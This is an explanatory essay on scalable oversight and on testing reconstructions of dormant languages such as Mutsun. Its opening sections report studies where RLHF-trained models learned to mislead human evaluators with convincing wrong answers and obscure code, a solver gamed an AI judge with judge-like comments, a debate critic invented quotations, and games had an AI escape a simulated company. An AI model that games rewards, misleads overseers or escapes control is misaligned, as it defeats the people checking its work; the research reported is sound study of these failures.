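All these experiments use a particular judge and a particular model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the model pulls further ahead. They had models play games in which one player supervises and the other tries to get past it, and rated the players as chess players are rated, by Elo score:

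P(supervisor wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − S)/400))

Here S is the supervisor's rating at the game and M is its opponent's. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the supervisor wins about 9% of the time.

They then compared each model's rating at a game with its general ability. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once more ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often supervision would succeed against a model 400 points ahead in general ability.

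| Game | Supervisor's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a flaw that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other methods, but its success rate is close to the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, so at this gap the judge adds almost nothing. As models got stronger, they became better judges of debates but not more persuasive debaters, so improving the judge was worthwhile. With hidden flaws in code, however, extra ability helped the model that planted them more than it helped the reviewer.

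The estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which people use a trusted model to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that one to supervise the next. Every step has to work, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps with a 90% chance each will all succeed 73% of the time. This can still be better than one big step with poor odds. But if the game favours the opponent even when the two players are equally able, adding steps only lowers the chance of success.

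These percentages come from models playing roles and assume that the lines continue, so it would be a mistake to treat them as forecasts. The measure of general ability was Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, so it partly measures approval.

### Training on approval

In most of these experiments the judge only gives a verdict. During training, the model also adapts to the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to the judge's accuracy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

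The researchers started with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained the first to score highly with a reward model. After observing that people typically checked code by running two or three simple tests, they rewarded the second for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. People with relevant experience then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

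Training the model raised the share of programs that people approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. People accepted 30% of the wrong programs before training and 48% afterwards. For wrong answers about the passages, the acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another.

Training had made the models' errors harder to detect. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong one, and its invented statistics sounded more relevant. The wrong programs now passed every test the evaluators thought to write, and were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. The evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they weren't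 making less effort.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models did become more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward. A judge who prefers Mutsun that sounds like hymns might create the same problem, but in this real case the trained model also made the judge worse at judging.

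The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time would surely have caught more. Still, a developer who read a few outputs would have thought the training had worked. Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did hardly better than guessing on these models.

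### Debate as a training method

The same thing can happen when an AI model is the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The rewards went up, but the accuracy of the answers rose only at first and then fell. The model had learned to write comments in its solutions as though it were the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

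Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. If a fraction r of the judge's votes went to the solution, the solver received r and the critic 1 − r, so the critic gained by exposing mistakes. The best accuracy was 74.74%, compared with 72.63% without the critic and 77.30% when training used the correct answers. By the measure from weak-to-strong training, with the plain AI judge as the starting point, debate recovered

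(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

of the gap. The gain is only two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling away. This is probably the more useful result, because someone training a model without an answer key can't tell when it has passed its peak.

In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because length impressed the judge. A limit of 150 words or fewer solved this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply fixed much of this problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something stops them. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions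 more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### The extrapolation objection

Every result so far comes from a task that somebody could score. This is the basis of the main objection to relying on these methods, which runs as follows:

1. People most need scalable oversight for outputs that nobody can score.
2. To show that an oversight method works, researchers compare its results with answers that they know to be right.
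3. They have therefore shown that it works only on outputs that somebody can score.
4. Outputs that nobody can score may differ from these in ways that affect the method.
5. If so, tests on scorable outputs may not reveal the problem.

It follows that success where nobody can score the result is an extrapolation, however good the experiments are.

Researchers need known answers to test a method, but there is reason to think that the outputs they can score differ in important ways from those no human can judge. Even among scorable tasks, weak-to-strong training recovered half the gap on some and a tenth on others. Burns and colleagues also point out that their large models had read a great deal of text by people who were good at these tasks. The supervisor only had to bring out an ability that was already in that text. A skill that no human ever had would not appear in anyone's writing, and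 might be harder to bring out. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make it easier for them to imitate a human supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also used the known answers while developing their techniques, checking their results against them many times, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process. Someone without those answers might have chosen a worse technique without knowing it.

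Defenders can reply that hiding the answers recreates most of the problem. Supervisors in a proper sandwiching experiment can't see the answers, so they are in the same position as if none existed. Researchers can also widen the gap while keeping the answer key by making the judge weaker instead of the model stronger, as Kenton and colleagues did. If a method kept working the first time, on many tasks and at many gaps, that should count as some evidence that it works. Sixty successes out of sixty would give us 95% confidence that the method fails less than 5% of the time.

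But that calculation assumes that the next task comes from the same pool as the other sixty. How far this is true depends on why the judges are missing. If people once had the competence and lost it, we may not have to extrapolate far. For example, to find out whether learners helped by a model can judge new Mutsun, we could run the experiment in a living language with few speakers. Learners would get only some old notebooks and a model that had seen very little of the language, and fluent speakers would check their verdicts. Mutsun grammar didn't become harder when its speakers died, so success in the living language would be good evidence about Mutsun, provided that the notebooks were of similar quality.

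When no human has ever been able to judge a kind of problem because it is too hard, any task that people can score for a test will be easier to judge. Experimenters can create a wide gap between judge and model by deliberately weakening the judge, but only on problems that some human has solved. These experiments can still be useful. If accuracy falls gradually as the gap widens, we have some basis for guessing what happens a little beyond the last point that anyone can score, but much less for guessing what happens far beyond it.

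The objection also weakens evidence of failure less than evidence of success. If people approve more wrong programs after training even on problems with known solutions, it would be odd to expect them to do better on problems that nobody can solve. A developer can therefore be more confident in rejecting a method based on scorable tasks than in approving one.

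## Testing against the surviving record

Oversight experiments depend on an answer key. For a dormant language, the closest substitute is the *surviving record*, which consists of the texts, field notes and recordings that competent people left. Researchers can't use the record to grade a new sentence, because no speaker ever heard it. But they can ask learners or a model to read or predict an unseen part of the record, then compare the results with the speakers' own words. The value of such a test depends a good deal on how the record was made.

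### The Mutsun sources

Mutsun is unusually well documented for a Californian language that lost its last fluent speaker so long ago. *Ethics and Revitalization of Dormant Languages* (Warner, Luna and Butler, 2007) describes three main sources. Felipe Arroyo de la Cuesta, a mission priest, collected words and sentences around 1816. C. Hart Merriam, a naturalist, did fieldwork in 1902 with one of the last fluent speakers. J. P. Harrington, a linguist, worked between 1922 and 1930 with that speaker's daughter, Ascensión Solórsano, the last person known to speak Mutsun fluently. His notes on the language and culture run to tens of thousands of pages.

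These sources are less independent than their dates suggest. Merriam and Harrington both relied on one family, so their agreement may reflect only that family's habits. Arroyo probably heard a wider range of people, but he didn't record how many, where they came from or whether they disagreed. In 1916 J. Alden Mason took down a little over two pages from another speaker, Josefa Velasquez, who was not closely related to Solórsano. He wrote *sawi* for "sing" where Arroyo and Harrington wrote *saawe*. This may be a difference of dialect, but two pages are too few to tell.

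Harrington was an excellent phonetician, and the sources establish most of Mutsun's individual sounds, word structure and basic syntax. Marc Okrand wrote a grammar in 1977 from parts of Harrington's notes. The notes contain little about intonation, though, so learners have to guess at it. They also know almost nothing about how conversation worked, since nearly all the material consists of separate sentences. Arroyo's sentences might have helped, but he alphabetized them by first letter, and nobody can now tell which ones belonged together.

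Word meanings are a constant problem because most Mutsun words reached English by *double translation*. The speaker and the fieldworker put a word into Spanish, and much later a researcher translated the Spanish into English. If each step preserved the meaning of 90% of words and errors were independent, about 81% would survive both. Mason treated two of Arroyo's words, *asit* and *asuryan*, as forms of a single word for "sparrow". Merriam, who recorded animal names carefully, had listed *asit* as "California jay", and Harrington later confirmed this. Without those two checks, today's learners might well use *asit* to mean "sparrow". Other cases are still open. The verb *huyni* is translated as "to fish", "to turn about" and "to cure", and Warner and colleagues can't say whether one meaning grew out of another, different words happened to sound alike, or somebody made an error.

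Even a single recorder may contradict himself. In nineteenth-century Tasmania, the surgeon Joseph Milligan recorded the phrase *yah! tahwattya* five times, with translations that included "woe's me", "cough" and "greeting". Constantine, in *Language Reclamation*, thinks it most probably meant something like "Hello, I'm sick". Tasmanian Aboriginal people have since built one language, palawa kani, from what remains of the island's many languages. They began by assessing how reliable each colonial recorder was. George Augustus Robinson, who recorded the most, had been dead for over a century. To find out which sounds he couldn't hear, they compared his notes on mainland Australian languages with other people's notes and with audio recordings, which is the same calibration that a semi-speaker needs.

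### Forms that nobody wrote down

If a model's Mutsun contains an ending that appears nowhere in the notes, it is tempting to mark it wrong. How good a reason that is depends on how common the ending would have been and how much speech the collectors recorded. If speakers used a form in a fraction p of their sentences, the chance that it is missing from n sentences is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If speakers used a form once in a thousand sentences, a surviving record of 200 sentences has an 82% chance of not containing it, and a record of 2,000 has a 14% chance. A form they used once in a hundred sentences would almost certainly appear in a record of 2,000. A form's absence is therefore decent evidence that speakers didn't use it if it ought to have been common, but very weak evidence if it would have been rare.

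The formula also assumes that collectors sampled speech at random, which they didn't. A collector who asks for the names of plants gets mostly plant names. A verb form that people used mainly to tease children might never come up in years of interviews, however often children heard it. Warner and colleagues think Mutsun probably had some ordinary words that no source recorded.

Sometimes a grammatical form is in the archive but nobody has looked for it. Some earlier linguists, working from small samples of the Tasmanian word lists, concluded that almost none of the original grammar survived and that a revived language would have to borrow English grammar. According to Constantine, people who later went through the full record word by word found regular ways of marking plurals, adjectives that followed their nouns, and suffixes with identifiable functions. They also had to watch for recorded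 forms that were a poor guide to the older language, such as the English plural *-s* on some words in later records from the settlement where the colonists held the survivors.

Anyone checking new Mutsun against the notes can confirm more than they can reject. Counting helps a little. It can show, for instance, which of two sets of pronouns speakers used more often, but using the rarer set isn't necessarily a mistake.

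### Reading an unseen text

Learners can't check whether they have understood the notes by rereading the same pages, because they built their grammar to fit those pages. They need a *held-out test*, which uses genuine material that the person or model being tested has not seen.

The Mutsun team came upon such a test by accident. By 2007 Warner, Luna and Butler could hold simple conversations in Mutsun, which they had learned almost entirely from isolated sentences. Then, for the first time, they found a piece of connected speech in Harrington's papers. They could read most of it easily, and its grammar resembled the way they had been speaking.

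This is modest evidence that Warner and colleagues understood how Mutsun sentences fit together, since a running text would probably have revealed a misunderstanding. They report the result in one sentence and give no counts, so "most" might mean 60% or 95%. They also judged the resemblance themselves, and they naturally hoped to find it. Like the semi-speakers who could follow Gaelic but not correct it, they may have passed over unfamiliar endings where the sense was clear. The text came from the same body of notes as the grammar, so it was unlikely to reveal a habit peculiar to Solórsano or a fault in Harrington's hearing, and a few more pages from Velasquez would have been a harder test.

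A stricter test would be easy to run. Somebody outside the team could choose a hundred sentences from pages the learners had not read and blank out one verb ending in each. The learners would fill in the blanks and write down what they thought each sentence meant before they saw the original or its Spanish translation. If the most common ending is right 40% of the time, learners would show very little by scoring 45% and a lot by scoring 80%. Some blanks would have two good answers, perhaps a past and a future, but the key would contain only the one Solórsano used. The score would then understate how well the learners know Mutsun, and no speaker is left who could correct the key.

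### Hidden letters in Greek and Latin

Held-out tests carry over easily to AI models when the task is to recover something people once wrote. They suit damaged inscriptions particularly well, because only one text can be right. They are much less useful for testing competence that no human has ever had, because archives contain no superhuman work to hold out.

In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022), Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues built a model called Ithaca from 78,608 Greek inscriptions. They set aside for testing the 7,811 whose catalogue numbers ended in 3. Because nobody knows what the lost letters were, they hid one to ten letters of undamaged text and tested how well Ithaca restored them. They scored each gap length separately and averaged the ten scores, so that long gaps counted as much as short ones. The error rate in the table is the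 number of single-letter changes needed to turn the guess into the original, as a percentage of the gap's length.

| Who restored the text | First choice exactly right (%) | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25.3 | 59.6 |
| Pythia, a model from 2019 | 32.6 | 47.0 |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8 | 26.3 |
| Historians with Ithaca's top 20 suggestions | 71.7 | 18.3 |

The historians were two graduate students with seven years of training, who could search the training texts for similar passages and averaged 50 restorations in two hours. Established specialists would presumably do better, and Assael and colleagues say the experiment was not a direct contest between people and machines. To get the result in the last row, historians who could restore only a quarter of the gaps unaided must usually have recognised the right answer among Ithaca's twenty suggestions, which included it 78.3%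 of the time. This suggests that partly competent judges can do quite well when something else produces the candidates.

Real damage is harder to restore than these gaps. About 17% of the gaps in the collection are longer than ten letters, and a stone that has lost one word has often lost the words around it too. Circularity is another problem. Ithaca's training texts included restorations that editors had printed in square brackets, so the model partly learned from scholars' guesses. Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca only offers suggestions for a historian to weigh, and that it should learn to produce plausible conjectures. That is fair for a research tool, but it doesn't show how often the suggestions are true. In another trial they had Ithaca restore an Athenian decree that lacks 378 letters. Its version differed from the standard edition in 45 places, which they count as mistakes.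 Since the carved letters are gone, some of those mistakes may be the editors' instead.

Another test of Ithaca used a group of Athenian decrees whose dates historians dispute. The collection gave the traditional early dates. After training without these decrees, Ithaca dated them on average 5 years from the later dates that recent scholars prefer, compared with 27 years for the traditional dates. So Ithaca had not simply reproduced the old labels. The result supports the later dating but can't settle the matter, because Ithaca learned from dates that were mostly other scholars' conclusions.

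Aeneas, a Latin successor to Ithaca, draws on more than 176,000 inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) gives its accuracy as 73% for gaps of up to ten letters, and 58% when the model doesn't know how long the gap is, as may happen on a badly broken stone. Both figures count a success if the right answer is among twenty suggestions. The comparable figure for Ithaca, which works on a different language, is 78%, not 62%. In a trial with 23 historians and 60 inscriptions, the historians did best with both the model's predictions and its list of similar inscriptions.

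### Kalamang from one grammar book

Translation is harder to test this way, because a sentence can have many good translations and the key has only one. The best-known attempt uses Kalamang, a Papuan language that still has speakers but has very little text online. *Machine Translation from One Book*, a benchmark that Tanzer and colleagues published in 2024, gives a model a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then tests it on translating sentences it hasn't seen. Someone learning Mutsun is in roughly the same position. Models did well enough that they seemed to be learning a language from a grammar book.

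Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the book helped a model translate. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, which come with English translations, from its explanations of the grammar, and gave each part to a Gemini model that is now old. The scores, out of 100, measure how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with the correct one.

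| What the model received | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating into Kalamang, the whole book was 3.6 points better. However, Aycock and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of words from the test sentences that appeared in the material, and that the explanations gave no significant benefit beyond their extra vocabulary. When they set the examples out neatly with a word-by-word analysis, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. A small translation model trained on the same examples, on one processor for an hour, scored 34.2.

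So the model could translate unseen sentences to a degree, but it relied more on the book's example translations than on its explanations of grammar. A held-out score measures how often the answers are right, but it doesn't show how the model reached them. That matters when someone asks for a sentence unlike any of the examples. To find out how the model reached its answers, researchers have to remove parts of the material it is given, as Aycock and colleagues did.

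They also had doubts about the benchmark. It had only 50 short, easy test sentences in each direction, and the person whose translations served as the human standard could have learned from the test while taking it. In later work by the Gemini team, the same person, who was not fluent, also rated the model's translations alongside their own. Aycock and colleagues had no Kalamang speaker to consult either. In another test, they asked the model to tell real Kalamang sentences from reordered versions, and acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee the reordered ones were wrong. Kalamang has competent judges, but the researchers found it infeasible to consult them.

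The direction of translation also affects how much a score means. As *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) points out, a model that knows English well can often turn a rough idea of what the foreign words mean into a sensible English sentence. To translate into the foreign language, it has to get that language's grammar right. A good English version of a Mutsun text would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the model could write Mutsun.

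More recent work suggests that models can learn to make better use of such materials. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave small models grammar extracts, dictionary entries and examples from other languages, and rewarded translations that resembled the correct ones. One model's score for translating into Kalamang, which they had kept out of the training, rose from 26 to 35 on a similar scale. They used the same measure for the reward and the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what the measure favours.

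They compared this reward method with ordinary training on correct translations, and the results depended on what the test held out. On new sentences in the training languages, ordinary training scored 60 and the reward method 52. On five languages not used in training, including Kalamang, ordinary training averaged 9 and the reward method 27, while the original model averaged 18. A developer who had held out only sentences, not whole languages, would have chosen ordinary training, even though it made the model worse at learning a new language.

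### Galen's rare words

For some old texts there is no translation to hide, but there are still scholars who can read the original. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had three commercial models translate passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten passages came from *On Mixtures*, which has two published English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had ever translated into English. At least two experts marked each of the 60 results against the Greek, without knowing which model had written it, and then met to settle their differences. They used *reference-free evaluation*, which means scoring an output with no correct answer to compare it with:

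score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

One critical error in a passage of 214 words costs nearly 12 points.

The models averaged 95.2 on *On Mixtures* and 79.9 on the recipes, and made 5 critical errors in the first book and 57 in the second. Two recipe passages full of mineral and plant names accounted for most of the gap. Without them, the recipes averaged 91.4. ChatGPT scored zero on one of the two passages. Some of the words also puzzle human translators, but the models failed on many that have a plain English equivalent too.

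Zainaldin and colleagues then counted the rare words in each passage, meaning words that appear fewer than 50 times in a ten-million-word collection of ancient Greek. Rare words made up more than 40% of the two disastrous passages and no more than 24% of any other. Across the ten recipe passages, the correlation between rare words and score was −0.97, but those two passages account for much of its strength. Without them, the correlation across the remaining eight is −0.71, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Rare-word counts are therefore more useful as a warning about extreme passages than as a way to predict small differences in quality.

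Counting rare words can warn of a bad translation even when nobody knows the right one. The usual automatic scores were less helpful. The ChatGPT translation that the experts had marked zero scored 73.3 on one of them, COMET, close to the recipe book's average of 76.3. Someone checking a sentence that a model wrote in Mutsun could similarly count how often each word occurs in the field notes, and trust the sentence less where the counts are low.

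### When the model has already read the test

Learners can usually say which pages they have read. With a large language model it is often impossible to find out, and if the test text was in its training data, it may be remembering the answers. This is *training-data contamination*. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction m of the test and would get a fraction a of the rest right by skill. Its score will be

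m + (1 − m) × a

A model that has memorised 30% of the test and has a skill of 40% on the rest scores 58%. Readers can't work out the 40% from the 58% unless they know how much of the test the model memorised.

The Galen study can't wholly rule out that the models drew on memorized translations. They may have been trained on the published translations of *On Mixtures*, and their versions shared more wording with those than their versions of the recipes shared with a translation made for the study. When Zainaldin and colleagues left out the worst recipe passages, most of the difference in quality disappeared, but the difference in shared wording hardly changed. Some of that difference would be expected anyway, because there were two translations of *On Mixtures* to match and only one of the recipes, and the models' wording was far from a copy. Zainaldin and colleagues conclude that memorization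 probably played some part. The recipes had no published translation, so they are the better guide to what models can do with Greek that nobody has yet put into English.

The Kalamang benchmark is a less reliable test than it looks, because it assumes that models have not met the language, yet a Kalamang grammar is openly available. For *LingGym*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected the source files of 18 grammars, including the Kalamang one, from public GitHub pages. A model that read this grammar in training would no longer be learning the language only from the material it is given in the test, even if it had never seen the test answers. Studies also differ on which languages count as unseen. Šnajdr and colleagues include Guarani among their five unseen languages because they left it out of their own training, but Aycock and colleagues class it as a language that models have already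 seen.

Better-known tests are in a worse state. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) compiles earlier contamination checks on models from around 2024. All seven models with a result for FLORES, a widely used set of translated sentences, show signs of contamination. One is a Llama model that Aycock and colleagues tested on FLORES sentences in Nepali and Guarani. Contamination probably affects their argument less than their scores, because they compared the same model with and without parts of a grammar book. But a model that has memorized the sentences gains less from the book, which could make the grammar look less useful than it is.

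The surest protection is to control the training data, as the makers of Ithaca did when they set aside a tenth of their inscriptions. People who test commercial models can't do that, so they look for material that has never been online, or try to keep what they have from spreading. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the Kalamang benchmark, prints none of its test questions for this reason. The Mutsun community decided to keep its dictionary and collected texts private for several years before publishing them, to give its members a head start. While they remain private, they could also serve as a clean test of a model's Mutsun, if the community wanted one and the company running the model didn't keep the questions for training.

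## Reconstruction, and the later finds that test it

The Mutsun notes don't record every word of the language. *Reconstruction* means inferring an unrecorded form or fact from rules, related cases and later evidence. Linguists mostly use the *comparative method*, which compares related languages and works back to their common ancestor. It works because sound change is largely regular. When speakers start to pronounce a sound differently, they usually do so in every word where it has the same surroundings.

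### A missing word for "dog"

Myaamia, Meskwaki and Ojibwe belong to the Algonquian family of North America.

| Meaning | Myaamia | Meskwaki | Ojibwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | alenia | neniwa | inini |
| two | niišwi | niishwi | niizh |

The first *n* in the Meskwaki and Ojibwe words for "man" corresponds to an *l* in Myaamia, but all three languages have *n* in "two". Both patterns recur in many other words, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The ancestral language probably had two different sounds, and speakers of Meskwaki and Ojibwe came to pronounce both as *n*.

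Suppose nobody had recorded the Myaamia word for "dog". The Meskwaki word is *anemoha* and the Ojibwe word is *animosh*. Linguists recognise *-oha* and *-osh* as later additions, which leaves something like *anem-*. The Myaamia word should therefore begin with *anem-* or *alem-*, but we can't tell which from these two languages. Nipmuck, a related language from Massachusetts, kept the two sounds apart, and Roger Williams noted in 1643 that its speakers said *alúm*. The Myaamia word should therefore begin with *alem-*. People did record it, and it is *alemwa*.

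Jessie Little Doe Baird, who began the Wampanoag revival, and the linguists she worked with used other Algonquian languages to fill gaps in the colonial documents. Revivers of Cornish have similarly borrowed from Welsh and Breton. For Myaamia, the linguist David Costa often had the word but not its full pronunciation, because French missionaries tended to leave out vowel length and a faint *h* before some consonants. Related languages helped show where these belonged.

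The method recovers sounds better than meanings. English *deer* corresponds regularly to German *Tier*, but *Tier* means any animal. The method also can't show whether people had stopped using a word. Delaware speakers in Oklahoma called a dog *mwekane*, from a different root, so someone who reconstructed their word from Nipmuck and Ojibwe could get every sound right and still produce a word they didn't use.

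### Why the order of events matters

A linguist who already knows the answers can usually find rules that produce them, if necessary by adding an exception for each word that doesn't fit. Suppose a correct theory has a 90% chance of predicting a certain consonant in a newly found text, and a false one has a 5% chance of doing so by luck. If the consonant turns up, the odds that the theory is correct rise by a factor of 0.9/0.05 = 18. But if the linguist had seen the text first and would have adjusted the rules until they fitted, a match was nearly certain whether or not the theory was correct, so the odds hardly change.

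A held-out test on an old page works as well as one on a later find if the old page had no influence on the theory. A later find makes that lack of influence easier to believe, because nobody could have seen it while forming the theory. A fit to pages already known can still be good evidence if the theory is simple and had few parts to adjust.

### Saussure's missing sounds

In 1879 Ferdinand de Saussure, a 21-year-old Swiss student, published a study of the vowels of Proto-Indo-European, the unrecorded ancestor of Greek, Latin, Sanskrit, English and many other languages. Many of its roots contained an *e* that disappeared in some forms. The Greek root *leip-*, "leave", for example, becomes *lip-* in the past tense. Other roots seemed to follow a different rule, switching between a long vowel and a short one, as in Greek *stā-* and *sta-*, "stand".

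Saussure proposed that both groups had once followed the same rule, and that the second had contained a sound that later vanished. He wrote it as A:

leip- → lip-

steA- → stA-

In both lines the *e* drops out. If A then disappeared, turning a preceding *e* into a long *ā* and otherwise leaving a short *a*, the results would be *stā-* and *sta-*. Saussure needed a second lost sound for some roots with a long *ō*. No known language had a consonant in these positions. He called the sounds "sonant coefficients" and didn't commit to a pronunciation. Hermann Möller, a Danish linguist, soon added a third and argued that they were consonants made in the throat. Most scholars were unconvinced.

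In 1906 archaeologists began to dig up thousands of clay tablets at Hattusa in Turkey. In 1915, two years after Saussure died, Bedřich Hrozný showed that their language, Hittite, was Indo-European. In 1927 the Polish linguist Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that Hittite had a consonant, written *ḫ*, where the theory predicted a lost sound. For example, Latin *pāstor*, "shepherd", has a long *ā*, and the related Hittite verb for "protect" is *paḫš-*. Latin *novāre*, "to renew", also has a long *ā*, and the Hittite verb is *newaḫḫ-*.

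This is very strong evidence that Saussure had put a real sound in the right place, because he worked from languages that had lost it, at a time when nobody could read Hittite. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the system. Hittite usually has no consonant where Möller's third sound should be, and Kuryłowicz supposed that Hittite had lost it. He may well have been right, but he made this adjustment after seeing the tablets. Most specialists now accept three lost consonants but still disagree about how they sounded.

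### Ventris and the tripod tablet

The second case is Linear B, the script that scribes in Crete and mainland Greece used for palace accounts on clay tablets. For half a century after Arthur Evans began finding the tablets, nobody could read them. Alice Kober, an American classicist, showed that some words changed their endings in regular ways. Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended her work into a grid that grouped signs likely to share a consonant or a vowel. The grid didn't show which sounds the signs stood for. In 1952 he guessed that certain words were Cretan place names such as Knossos and Amnisos. This gave him the sounds of a few signs, and he used the grid to work out others. Greek words began to appear, though he had expected a language closer to Etruscan.

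Michael Ventris circulated his proposed sound values for the Linear B signs in June 1952. That summer Carl Blegen's team dug up more tablets at Pylos, and the following spring Blegen tried the values on one of them, an inventory with a drawing beside each entry.

| Signs, with Ventris's values | Greek meaning | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| ti-ri-po-de | two tripods | A tripod and the number 2 |
| qe-to-ro-we | four-handled | A cup with four handles |
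| ti-ri-o-we-e | three-handled | A cup with three handles |
| a-no-we | without handles | A cup with no handles |

Blegen wrote to Ventris, "Is coincidence excluded?" It practically was, because the drawings on the tablet showed the meaning without any knowledge of the script. Even a person who knew no Greek could have counted the handles. Ventris also couldn't have adjusted his sound values to fit the tablet, since nobody had read it yet.

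The tablet couldn't confirm the values of signs that don't appear on it, and more than a dozen rare signs still have no agreed value. It also did little to resolve ambiguous spellings. Linear B uses the same signs for *l* and *r* and omits many consonants at the ends of syllables, so a word with no drawing beside it may fit several Greek words. The classicist A. J. Beattie continued to argue that such loose rules let Ventris find Greek wherever he looked. His objection was fair for single words, but it doesn't explain well why Ventris's readings matched four drawings.

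### Russenorsk

A recent attempt to reconstruct a language with AI models has had no such find to test it. Russian and Norwegian traders once did business in Russenorsk, a *pidgin*, or simplified language for people with no language in common. Tikhonov, Bykova and colleagues (2025), in *Smotrom tvoja på ander drogoj verden! Resurrecting Dead Pidgin with Generative Models*, asked whether models could work out its rules. They took 691 entries from Wiktionary and an earlier scholarly book, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet group them, and spent several days removing false groupings and entries the model had invented. They then gave the resulting dictionary to Sonnet and to OpenAI's o1 and asked for hypotheses about where the words came from and how their sounds had changed. For hypotheses about grammar, they added example sentences.

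The researchers compared the models' answers with 27 properties of Russenorsk that scholars had already described. A match could come from analysing the dictionary, but also from scholarship in a model's training data or general knowledge of pidgins. So they ran two controls. The first named Russenorsk but supplied an empty dictionary, and the second asked about an invented pidgin, also with no dictionary.

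| What the model received | Properties matched, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Dictionary (Sonnet) | 21 |
| Dictionary (o1) | 17 |
| Empty dictionary, Russenorsk named | 2 |
| No dictionary, invented pidgin | 5 |

Together, the two models matched 22 properties with the dictionary, 17 of which appeared in neither control. The 17 include the verb ending *-om* and the replacement of Norwegian vowels such as *ø*. The other five are properties a model could guess about almost any pidgin, such as the absence of articles, so matching them is not evidence that the model learned anything from the Russenorsk material.

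The answer key can be unreliable, for example on word order. With the dictionary, the models proposed that the verb came before its object. This was marked wrong because one scholar thinks the verb more often came last. Tikhonov and colleagues checked the texts and found the two orders about equally common, with the models' order slightly more frequent.

I would put less weight on the 17 than on the controls that isolated them.

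Testing with an empty dictionary doesn't entirely rule out memory, because real entries might trigger recall of scholarship that the name alone did not. The count also leaves out the models' other proposals, which nobody checked, so the models' error rate is unknown. The scholars had worked from much the same texts, so a match mainly shows that a model interpreted the evidence as they did.

Tikhonov and colleagues also had Sonnet translate 35 sentences that survive in Russian, Norwegian and Russenorsk. The scores are out of 100 and, much like the Kalamang scores, measure shared runs of letters. Untranslated Norwegian sentences score about 17 against the Russenorsk ones because the two languages share so many words.

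| What the model received | Norwegian to Russenorsk | Russian to Russenorsk | Russenorsk to Norwegian | Russenorsk to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, examples and rules | 56.8 | 67.7 | 46.2 | 37.5 |
| Dictionary and rules | 32.0 | 29.2 | 45.8 | 38.5 |
| Rules only | 22.7 | 22.4 | 38.6 | 33.6 |
| Nothing | 20.4 | 19.7 | 40.0 | 33.2 |

The example sentences behind the top row's high scores came largely from the same sources as the test, and the model seems to have copied them. Without them, scores for translation into Russenorsk fall by 25 to 39 points. The rules, which are the actual reconstruction, add only two or three points to the model's score with no help, less than the dictionary adds. Translation out of Russenorsk hardly depends on the examples, rules or dictionary, since most of the words are recognisable from Russian and Norwegian.

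The model also put a folk tale about a wish-granting tree into Russenorsk, but there is no original to compare it with. Tikhonov and colleagues concede that their approach is "not strictly falsifiable" and that the results are hardly translations in the usual sense. They are right about the tale, but some of the rules could still fail a test. Two of the models' proposals, that fish names came from the language of the main fishing area and that speakers preferred words ending in vowels, have no direct support in the literature. A trader's letter found in an archive could support or contradict them, and nobody could adjust the proposals to fit it because they are already online.

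### Models trained on dated text

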